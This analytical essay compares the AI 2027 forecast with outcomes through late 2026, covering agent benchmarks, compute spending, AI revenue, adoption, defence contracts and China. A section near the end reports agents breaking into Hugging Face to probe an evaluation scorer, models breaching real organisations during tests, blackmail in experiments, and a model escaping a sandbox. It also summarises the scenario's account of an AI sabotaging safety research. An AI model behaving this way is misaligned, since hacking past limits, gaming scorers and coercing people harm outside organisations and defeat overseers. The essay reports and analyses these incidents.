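The evidence that agents lagged comes from the two numerical forecasts in the footnotes to AI 2027's first chapter. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), posted in mid-July, compared these forecasts with actual results. The best score on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, was 45.2%, compared with a forecast of 65%. The SWE-bench Verified score was also about ten points below its forecast. The post dismissed a public tracker that gave the scenario "100% accuracy", because the predictions marked correct were obvious,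 vague or already true in April. It suggested that if everything took twice as long, self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 instead of 2027.

One of AI 2027's co-authors replied that he mostly agreed and that the results should make people's timelines slightly longer. He also explained that he had meant "mid-2025" to run until the end of August. That end date makes the forecast look more accurate, because a comment quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027* puts the best OSWorld score at 60% on 4 August, counting every type of entry. OpenAI's Operator agent had scored 38% before the scenario came out. From that baseline, agents had achieved about a quarter of the predicted gain by mid-July and about four-fifths by 4 August. By the end of the year the best score was 72.6%, so the forecast came true no more than four months late.

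For 2026, AI 2027 describes Agent-1 as more reliable than its predecessor but still like a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". This fairly describes how OpenAI's researchers were using agents that autumn. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reported that the agents often needed close supervision, because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

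Agents have also improved at the personal errands in AI 2027's opening scene. OpenAI built a test of everyday tasks, such as filling a grocery cart or making a budget, and users helped write the marking criteria. Astra scored 80% overall, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Because OpenAI was testing its own product, the score is weak evidence of Astra's exact level, but a gain of 30 points in nine months is large.

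### Computer use, hacking and research engineering

AI 2027 next forecast an OSWorld score of 80% in early 2026. It equated that score with the performance of a skilled non-expert, although an earlier footnote had put such a person at 70%. By the end of 2025, agents had already matched people by the footnote's standard but were still about seven points short of the 80% standard.

One commenter on the July post warned that OSWorld marked answers on live websites against fixed solutions, so correct work could fail once a site changed, and guessed that scores might level off around 70%. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reports a score of 72.6% on a newer version, OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on that version and took about 75 minutes per task, while Astra took about 40. The best score on the original test at the end of 2025, nine months earlier, was also 72.6%, but the match is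 a coincidence and doesn't mean that computer use had not improved. The OSWorld 2.0 scores can't show whether agents reached 80% on the original test, which is the one AI 2027 named.

AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, in early 2026, which it equated with the ability of a top professional team on tasks that take such teams four hours. The best score at the end of 2025 was 82%, so progress was at most slightly behind the forecast. Developers have since moved on to harder tests. OpenAI's announcement reports that Astra scored 100% on one of them, ExploitBench. That score shows progress beyond what Cybench could measure, but it doesn't show how early or late Astra was.

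Research engineering was further behind the forecast. AI 2027 predicted a score of 1.3 on RE-Bench for early 2026, the level of top experts given eight hours per problem. The best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, which was above the human baseline of 1 but less than halfway from there to the predicted score.

### From passing a test to finishing the job

The 50% and 80% horizons show how quickly an agent's usefulness shrinks as people demand more reliability. GPT-5's two horizons imply that its odds of success rose by a factor of about 1.8 each time a task's length was halved. If the same pattern held for much shorter tasks, GPT-5 would have succeeded 99% of the time only on tasks of about half a minute. An employer can use an agent with a 50% success rate if they can check its work and discard what is bad, but otherwise they need a rate much closer to 99%.

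METR's tasks are also easier than real work in some respects, because they are self-contained and a computer can usually mark them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' actual tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably between two and three hours in October, less than a tenth of the working-week horizon that METR reported a month later. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

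Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data like these undermine both METR's chart and AI 2027. He thinks tests favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark them, and forecasts based on such tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He also finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend predicts.

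Naam is right about the level, but the evidence on growth is less clear. In October, agents did better on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that lower success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is compatible with METR's trend. Agents may be getting much better at sometimes completing long tasks, while the length they can complete reliably grows slowly. AI 2027 did allow for some of the gap between tests and real work. Its forecast for the superhuman coder combined METR's trend with estimates of how much harder real tasks would be.

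A model's pass rate on automated tests can be well above the share of its work that a software maintainer would accept. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge as written, because of problems such as missing tests and poor formatting. The sample was small and the model is now old, so the results are weak evidence about Astra.

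Work that depends on judgment is harder still to test. In one of METR's November tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of weakness is consistent with AI 2027, in which "research taste" (knowing which experiments are worth running) remains difficult to train even in March 2027, when the AI can do any coding task. But in the scenario, Agent-2 already matches the lower quarter of OpenBrain's scientists on research taste in January 2027, and METR's results give little sign that public models are close to that.

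| Claim | AI 2027's forecast | Result | Did AI 2027 make the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches research-level mathematics | None | 97.6% on corrected FrontierMath Tier 4; certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis | No |
| Coding horizon by the end of 2026 | About three working weeks at 80% success | About one working week in November, probably at 50% success | Only through its forecasting model |
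| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5%, then 80.9% by the end of 2025 | Yes, in a footnote |
| OSWorld | 65% by mid-2025, 80% in early 2026 | 60% in early August 2025, 72.6% by the end of the year | Yes, in footnotes |
| Cybench | 85% in early 2026 | 82% at the end of 2025 | Yes, in a footnote |
| RE-Bench | 1.3 in early 2026 | 1.13 at the end of 2025 | Yes, in a footnote |
| Agents work reliably in 2025 | The opposite: "in practice unreliable" | Unreliable | No |

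## Investment, revenue and economic adoption

AI 2027's economic forecasts cover spending on data centres and chips, AI developers' revenue from selling access to their models, and customers' use of those models. In late 2026, spending was ahead of the scenario, and revenue matched or exceeded it. Use across the wider economy was growing much more slowly, though AI 2027 forecast little about this.

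### Capital spending

AI 2027's figures for computing power come from *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by co-author Dean (2025). *Compute Forecast* projected worldwide spending on AI data centres of $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027.

The closest published figure is capital spending (on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment) by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). By the end of October they expected to spend $720–740 billion, Fitzgerald calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

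Dean's figures cover AI spending worldwide, while the four companies' totals include everything they build. In the third quarter, for example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion, and much of the rest presumably went on warehouses and delivery. At that rate, about $77 billion of Amazon's spending in 2026 would have little to do with AI. But the four-company total also leaves out Oracle, the smaller cloud companies, all of China and SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee. SpaceX planned to invest $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times, though some of that will pay for rockets. The AI spending left out is probably larger than the non-AI spending included, which would put AI spending in 2026 above Dean's $600 billion by an unknown amount.

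The 2025 forecast was fairly easy because the four companies had already announced plans to spend $320 billion that year, which Dean listed in his supplement. The 2026 forecast is a better test because much less was public. Dean expected spending to grow by 50% in 2026, but the four companies' spending is growing by almost 80%.

The right comparison for a single year's spending is Dean's $600 billion, not the $1 trillion in "global AI capex" that AI 2027's website shows for 2026. According to the small print, the larger figure is the cost of owning all the computing equipment in use, including equipment bought in earlier years, so comparing actual spending with it would make that spending look too low.

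The four companies can no longer easily pay for this growth out of their earnings. Their free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion. The four companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting their results. Fitzgerald still thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion together in 2027, as much as Dean forecast for the whole world, but that depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders. Spending on this scale is evidence of how much demand for AI executives expect, but not of actual demand.

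### From dollars to chips

Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more computing power. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 (a chip in wide use in 2024), to grow from 18 million at the end of 2025 to 40 million a year later. He expected the cost of each H100-equivalent to fall from $25,000 to $20,000. If it had stayed at $25,000, the same number of chips would cost 25% more. The four companies' spending is about 22% above Dean's figure for 2026, so higher prices alone could explain the difference.

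Spending on a data centre adds no computing power until the building is finished. In the third quarter, about 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went on data centres rather than servers and networking equipment. Delays can also reduce spending even when demand hasn't fallen. In October, Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

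The AI Futures Project judged growth in compute to be mostly on pace as of the end of 2025. The figures for OpenAI support this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's data-centre capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts, close to OpenBrain's 2 gigawatts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before, which implies nearly $17 billion in 2025. Dean forecast that the leading company would spend $16 billion in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026.

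OpenAI's power capacity may still fall behind OpenBrain's during 2026. OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI used 12 gigawatts to illustrate this. Going from 1.9 to 12 gigawatts in two years would require capacity to multiply by about 2.5 each year. At that steady rate, OpenAI would have 4.8 gigawatts at the end of 2026, compared with OpenBrain's 6. If OpenAI meets its own target, it would be slightly ahead of Dean's figure of about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

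### The largest training run

The industry's total compute can also grow without any company using much more of it to train a single model. AI 2027 measures training runs in FLOP, the number of calculations they involve. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In AI 2027's scenario, Agent-0, OpenBrain's public model in late 2025, took 10²⁷, and Agent-1 took four times as much between July 2025 and February 2026.

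Dean got the figure for Agent-1 by multiplying several estimates. The world has an average of 18 million H100-equivalents during the training period, OpenBrain uses 9% of them, and it devotes 40% of its share to training. That leaves about 650,000 H100-equivalents running for eight months. If either share is lower, the run is smaller, even if the world's stock of chips matches the forecast.

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that no training run up to the end of 2025 was substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. If that is right, companies bought roughly as many chips as the scenario predicted but used them differently. They could have served more customers, run more experiments or trained several models instead of one very large one. Models still improved considerably during 2025, so progress that year did not require a record-breaking run. A grader who combines spending, chips and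 the largest training run into a single "compute" result would miss this difference.

### Revenue in 2025 and 2026

Dean based his revenue forecast on just two figures, OpenAI's $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024. He assumed growth would slow gradually, giving the leading company $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. As a check, he cited work by the forecasting group FutureSearch on the fastest-growing companies in history. FutureSearch concluded that growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years would set a record but fit the trend, because each record-holder had grown faster than the last.

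AI 2027's revenue forecast for 2025 was accurate. Most estimates put OpenAI's revenue for the year at about $13 billion. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the figure was "well more" than that, and SiliconANGLE (2025) then raised its estimate to $15 billion. OpenAI ended the year with a run rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

For 2026, Dean's table gives annual revenue of $45 billion, compared with $35 billion on AI 2027's website. He also mentions a year-end run rate of $50 billion, close to the $55 billion in the authors' grading. His two figures are hard to reconcile, because a company that took in $45 billion while tripling in size would end the year with a run rate of about $75 billion.

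OpenAI earned $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The story, from Bloomberg, relies on one unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That figure had not grown in two months, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections.

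If the scenario's run rate grows steadily from $18 billion to $55 billion over 2026, it passes $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI was therefore about two months ahead at the end of September and on schedule two months later. Its full-year revenue should be about $35 billion, which is also close to the scenario's. First-quarter revenue was probably between $5 billion and $6.7 billion, second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion, and the current run rate would bring in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter.

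Anthropic was further ahead, with reported third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. The scenario's leading company would not reach that level until about March 2027. Anthropic's reported growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. AI 2027 describes a single leading company, so the result depends on which real company it is compared with. In April 2025 OpenAI was the obvious choice, and Dean used its past revenue for his forecast. By late 2026 a grader could reasonably use Anthropic instead, but should choose the company before looking up the numbers.

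| | AI 2027's leading company | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 2026 | $35 billion on the website, $45 billion in Dean's table | About $35 billion if the run rate stays flat | About $33 billion by the end of September |
| Run rate | $55 billion at the end of 2026 | About $50 billion at the end of November | About $68 billion, from third-quarter revenue |
| Valuation | $2.5 trillion or $3 trillion at the end of 2026 | $1.25 trillion in November | $1.4 trillion sought in a public listing |
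| Basis of the real figures | Not applicable | Revenue from press reports, not audited accounts; valuation confirmed by the company | Revenue as reported by the company |

The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so their figures aren't fully comparable. For example, a developer that sells through a cloud provider can count everything the customer pays or only the part the developer keeps.

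OpenAI's reported annual recurring revenue also depended on accounting. In late September, Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure far above the scenario's path. Six weeks later, Blake reported in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) that the figure was now $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. Blake's short article is a weak source, but $50 billion fits third-quarter revenue of $10 billion much better. That quarterly revenue equals $40 billion a year, so a run rate of $70 billion at the end of September would have required extraordinary growth within the quarter. A grader who used the September report would have put OpenAI several months ahead of AI 2027 and then had to withdraw that result in November.

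### Valuation

Valuations were further behind the scenario. According to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026), OpenAI raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which its finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed on television. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March and had hoped for $1.4 trillion in November. AI 2027's authors gave a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company in 2026, and Lifland later found that the scenario showed $3 trillion for December. The scenario's leading company is worth $1 trillion in April, so if its valuation rises steadily, it passes $1.25 trillion around the end of May.

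Most of the gap between the leading company's valuation in the scenario and OpenAI's actual valuation comes from how much investors pay for each dollar of revenue. In the scenario, the leading company is worth about 45 times its annualized revenue at the end of 2026. OpenAI was worth about 25 times its own in November, the same multiple as at the end of 2025. At the scenario's multiple, OpenAI would have been worth nearly $2.3 trillion.

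Investors may doubt that revenue will keep growing so fast, or that it will ever produce a profit. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, excluding $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. AI 2027 also predicted heavy losses, with OpenBrain spending $40 billion on compute in 2026 and earning $35 billion, but it was wrong about how willing investors would be to overlook them.

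### How many firms use AI, and what they gain

AI 2027 says less about adoption than about investment, and its adoption forecasts are mostly cautious. It predicted that computer-using assistants would struggle to find users in 2025, and they did. OpenAI and Walmart tested a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT, but the results were disappointing, according to an opinion piece in Observer (2026). Walmart did better with an assistant in its own app. About half the app's users had tried it, and their orders were 35% larger on average than other customers'. That may be partly because people who shop more are more likely to try the assistant.

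The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). At that rate, the share would rise by about a third in a year. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter.

Large companies have gone further in adopting AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. A survey of managers can't measure profit effects precisely, and the share would not change if the effect grew at firms that already reported one. Still, if wider use of agents had quickly made AI profitable for many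 more firms, the share should have risen.

In software, some of AI's productivity gains are lost between writing code and getting people to use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). People still have to decide what to build, check it, fix it and release it, and if these steps take as long as before, faster coding leaves a backlog. New programs also have to compete for users who already have programs they like. Coding is the work AI does best, so the gap may be at least as large in other occupations.

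### Jobs and the stock market in late 2026

AI 2027 predicts modest disruption to jobs in late 2026, with turmoil only for junior software engineers. The evidence on young workers is compatible with this. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but it did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

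Observer argued that AI 2027 got the economic effects wrong because they began earlier and more unevenly than it described. Observer cited Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures for the last quarter of 2025, when 5.7% of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.4% of all workers, and 42.5% of recent graduates were underemployed, the highest share since 2020. These figures cover graduates in every field, including many whose jobs have little to do with AI, and a weak market for new hires could produce the same pattern. Observer's point about timing is reasonable, since AI 2027 first mentions job losses in its chapter on late 2026. But both accounts have the losses falling on junior workers, so they differ mainly about when the losses started.

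The only number in this part of AI 2027, a 30% rise in the stock market during 2026, looks too high. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stood at about 7,644 in mid-November, as shown on 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That was roughly 12% above its level of about 6,850 at the end of 2025. A 30% gain would put the index at about 8,900 by the end of December. Share prices depend on interest rates, politics and much else besides AI, so this miss is weak evidence about AI progress.

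### How revenue can outrun adoption

Revenue can grow much faster than the number of customers if each customer spends more. If OpenAI's business customers had increased by a third in a year while its revenue from them tripled, the average customer would have been spending more than twice as much. Coding tools are a clear example. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, after its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Programmers are a small part of the workforce, but they can keep several agents running all day, and each agent uses far more computing power than a chatbot does to answer a question.

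Surveys of firms also leave out people who pay for AI themselves. Friar put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion and said consumers and businesses each provided half of OpenAI's revenue. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, so the consumer half averages about $17 a month per paying user. More than nine in ten users pay nothing and bring in only a little advertising money, though they count fully towards adoption.

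A firm pays for AI from the first month but may not gain much until it has reorganised its work and trained its staff. Until then, its spending adds to AI developers' revenue without raising its own profits. The same figures would appear if the firm were wasting its money, and it could take years to tell whether the benefits were delayed or were never coming.

### The argument over what revenue shows

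In the spring of 2026, Newman and two of AI 2027's authors argued about this on Newman's blog, Second Thoughts. Newman had written that businesses can struggle to integrate AI into their work. He also objected that the 65% pace from the February grading mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are not directly related to what AI can do in the real world. He acknowledged that AI companies' revenue was doing better, at 80% of the prediction.

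Lifland explained that the 80% was the average of the revenue and valuation scores. Valuation had scored 0.44, so revenue must have scored about 1.16, which put it ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo added that revenue had kept rising since the grading, and argued that it is "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". Lifland thought that anecdotes about firms struggling with AI deserved little weight next to the revenue trend, which suggested that many businesses were integrating AI quickly.

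Newman agreed that revenue deserved a lot of attention. OpenAI and Anthropic then had a combined revenue run rate of about $60 billion, which he considered extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for AI as powerful as its benchmark scores implied. He would expect such a shortfall if firms found AI hard to integrate and models had weaknesses that benchmarks didn't detect.

The authors compared revenue with their forecast, while Newman compared it with what the models seemed able to do, so revenue can be high by the first standard and low by the second. Newman's claim is harder to test because nobody has a reliable way to convert a benchmark score into expected revenue. The authors' claim has held up well. By late 2026 the two companies' combined run rate was nearly $120 billion, about twice what it had been during the argument, ignoring differences in their accounting.

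The evidence on adoption partly supports Newman, though. Lifland was right that revenue is better evidence than anecdotes, but so are the surveys and the software study. They suggest that many firms are using more AI without yet getting much more from it. Revenue shows that customers think AI is worth paying for, or at least worth trying. A firm that tries AI for six months and then gives up adds as much to revenue during those months as one that comes to depend on it. It would help to know how many customers renew and increase their spending, but the published totals don't show this.

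OpenAI's flat run rate in October and November could mean that some customers had finished experimenting or had moved to a competitor, but two months is too short to tell. Anthropic's growth also slowed, from over 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which would still be more than a fourfold increase if sustained for a year.

Revenue also excludes most of the benefit to the billion or so people who use ChatGPT for free. It excludes the work that AI does inside the companies that develop it too, because they don't pay themselves for their own models. In AI 2027, that internal work is what speeds up research, so revenue could match the scenario while the research speedup was far behind it.

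## Security, government and competition

Most of AI 2027's claims about security and government are dated events, so a grader has to decide which real event, if any, corresponds to each one. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) attempted this. FutureSearch, the forecasting group whose revenue research Dean cited, had also supplied one of the timelines published with AI 2027, which was more cautious than the authors' own. The update's author found "an unnerving number of parallels" and moved their forecast for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031, but admitted that a story is hard to grade because there is no way to measure how many details were right or how close they came.

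The table lists FutureSearch's main parallels, with dates from the scenario's own text.

| AI 2027's event | Real event | What matches | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department begins contracting OpenBrain, late 2026 | Anthropic signs a $200 million contract, July 2025 | The event | More than a year early |
| OpenBrain staff who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs, May 2027 | Government designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk", February 2026 | Official distrust of safety advocates | A whole company instead of employees, and a different cause |
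| White House plans for using the Defense Production Act, August 2027 | Pentagon threatens Anthropic with the act, early 2026 | The law | The purpose |
| Training in coding and browsing makes Agent-1 a good hacker, late 2025 | Anthropic reports Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, April 2026 | The cause and the effect | The date, though how far depends on the passage chosen |
| Tests suggest Agent-2 could escape and survive on its own, January 2027 | Mythos breaks out of a restricted environment when told to try, April 2026 | A company's own tests reveal the ability | Mythos did not copy itself or survive elsewhere |
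| OpenBrain withholds Agent-2, January 2027 | Anthropic restricts Mythos to about 40 organisations, April 2026 | The public does not get the model | Anthropic published what it could do |

### Defence contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

FutureSearch placed the contracting forecast in early 2026, but it belongs to AI 2027's chapter on late 2026. The mistake makes the real contract look six to nine months early, when it was at least 15 months early. FutureSearch also quoted the reworded forecast, about "scaling up" contracts, from Kokotajlo and colleagues' current website.

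The reworded forecast did come true. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) reports that the potential value of the department's AI contracts rose from $4.3 billion in 2024 to $90.7 billion in 2026, or 98.9% of the federal total. Potential value is the most the contracts could pay out, so actual spending may be far lower.

The dispute began because Anthropic would not drop certain limits on how the military could use its models. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies connected to foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic sued, as the trade publication GovConWire reported, and a federal judge blocked the designation as illegal retaliation for the company's speech.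 But in early October Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a weekly survey of AI news, reported that Anthropic had lost a court ruling.

FutureSearch argued that the politics were the same as in AI 2027, because officials treated a commitment to safety as disloyalty. But in the scenario, the government demands security clearances for OpenBrain's staff after China steals Agent-2, and safety sympathisers lose their jobs because they might leak information. OpenBrain remains the government's favourite. In reality, the dispute did not stem from a theft, and the government punished the company over the terms of a contract.

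The match is weaker still on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over private industry. In AI 2027, the act is the legal basis for a plan to take over rival companies' data centres and raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. In reality, the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic remove safety restrictions. FutureSearch recognised that OpenAI's friendly relationship with the government was closer to OpenBrain's than Anthropic's was.

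### Mythos and Agent-2

Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic's testers attributed Mythos's ability to find these flaws to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. AI 2027 gives nearly the same explanation for Agent-1's hacking ability, which makes this the best match on FutureSearch's list.

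Whether Mythos was early depends on which passage of AI 2027 a grader compares it with. In the forecast, Agent-1 is already a good hacker in late 2025. When the AI Futures Project graded that year, it thought models were very good at helping human hackers but was unsure how well they could work alone. Mythos showed that models could hack well alone, but a few months later than forecast. Agent-2 is closer to Mythos in skill. In February 2027, Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. If Mythos was as good as Agent-2, it arrived about ten months early, which gives a pace score of about 1.8.

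A February scorecard, *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), had already put hacking about 11 months ahead of the scenario because Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. Opus 4.6 and Mythos can't both have matched Agent-2 if Mythos was much better at hacking. AI 2027 gives no hacking score for Agent-2, so the size of the lead depends on what each grader considers equivalent to it.

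In AI 2027, hacking and research ability rise together because both come from skill at coding. The real models became dangerous at hacking while still speeding up research far less than Agent-2 does.

The restricted release was also less secretive than the one in AI 2027. FutureSearch quoted a condensed version of the forecast: "Model kept internal; knowledge limited to elite silo". In the full text, OpenBrain cites Agent-2's dangers but withholds it mainly to keep using it for its own research. Apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 officials know its full abilities. Anthropic, by contrast, published its test results and let outside companies use Mythos to fix their software. Two months later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards, according to a chronology on the personal site jdinkla (2026). In AI 2027 the public gets nothing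 comparable from OpenBrain until July 2027, six months after the company withholds Agent-2.

According to the same chronology, the US government ordered access suspended for foreign nationals within four days of Fable 5's release. In October Mowshowitz reported that the White House was cutting off the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Both resemble AI 2027's account of May 2027, when America's allies don't know what OpenBrain's latest models can do. In the scenario, however, OpenBrain itself keeps the British institute uninformed. It promised to share models before deployment, but it doesn't count internal use as deployment.

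### Agents acting without permission

In AI 2027, the first strong evidence that an AI is working against its makers comes in September 2027, when tests suggest that Agent-4 is quietly sabotaging safety research. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought an AI in its position would gain more by keeping the company's trust than by risking discovery.

The incidents of 2026 involved weaker systems and were much less subtle. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency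 reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents fit part of AI 2027's explanation of misalignment. In the scenario, training rewards success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, so the models learn to pursue success and treat the rules as obstacles. METR's finding about the scorer is consistent with that, but it does not show that the agents had a long-term plan like Agent-4's, so the incidents don't count as an early arrival of Agent-4.

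*AI 2027 vs. Reality* made a similar comparison even before these incidents. It put scheming and deception at least 18 months ahead of schedule, partly because Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in 84–96% of runs in controlled experiments. But in AI 2027's chapter on late 2025, Agent-1 already tells serious lies in "a few rigged demos", so the experiments were roughly on time. The scorecard also put sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) 11 months ahead by comparing real models with Agent-2, although Agent-1 is already often sycophantic in late 2025. Its central claim, that alignment problems arrived before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them, therefore depends heavily on matching real behaviour to the wrong chapters.

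### What an early event means

The Defense Department began contracting with a leading AI company more than a year earlier than AI 2027 predicted, which is a miss if the forecast is judged on its dates. The early contract is also little evidence of how fast AI is progressing, because a department can sign a contract for weak AI as easily as for strong AI.

AI 2027 was wrong about when AI would become skilled at hacking but right about why. Mythos became a skilled hacker because it got better at coding, as the scenario predicted. Forecasters should therefore keep the reasoning, change the date, and expect further gains in coding to bring further gains in hacking. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic doesn't support AI 2027's reasoning in the same way, because nothing in the scenario would have led a reader to expect it.

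Predicted events can also happen early but in a different causal order. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summarised the scenario as one in which the US government "wakes up in early 2027", perhaps because it sees that AI could give it a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare, and then draws AI companies into a relationship like that of defence contractors. Anthropic signed its contract in July 2025, the government punished the company in February 2026, and Anthropic revealed Mythos's abilities in April, so Mythos can't have caused either of the earlier events. A grader who counts all three as early successes gives the scenario credit for events that didn't happen in the predicted order. The government's involvement in 2026 also isn't evidence that AI capabilities had reached the level predicted for early 2027.

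Chance also makes lists of parallels look more impressive. AI 2027 contains dozens of claims, and there is so much AI news in a year that a reader can find something similar to many of them. FutureSearch listed the resemblances but, except on China, not the claims that had no counterpart. Its list is good evidence that AI 2027 identified some of the right issues, but it can't be used to measure the scenario's overall accuracy.

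### China

AI 2027 predicted that China would begin a national AI effort in mid-2026. This is the largest political event in its chapters for that year, and it is probably a miss. In March 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave a 9% chance that China's government would nationalise AI research by late 2026. By August, AI 2027's authors doubted that the effort had begun. Such an effort would be hard to hide for long, because it would gather most new chips and the best researchers at one site.

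FutureSearch took China's absence from the year's events as a reason to expect it to matter less in future, but allowed that its activities might simply be unknown. That caution matters more for the theft of model weights, which AI 2027 dates to February 2027. Throughout 2026, Chinese officials in the scenario are only deciding whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model. Even if no theft is reported in February, that would be weak evidence against the forecast, because outsiders might not learn of a real theft for some time. In the scenario, OpenBrain reports the theft to the White House, and no public announcement is described.

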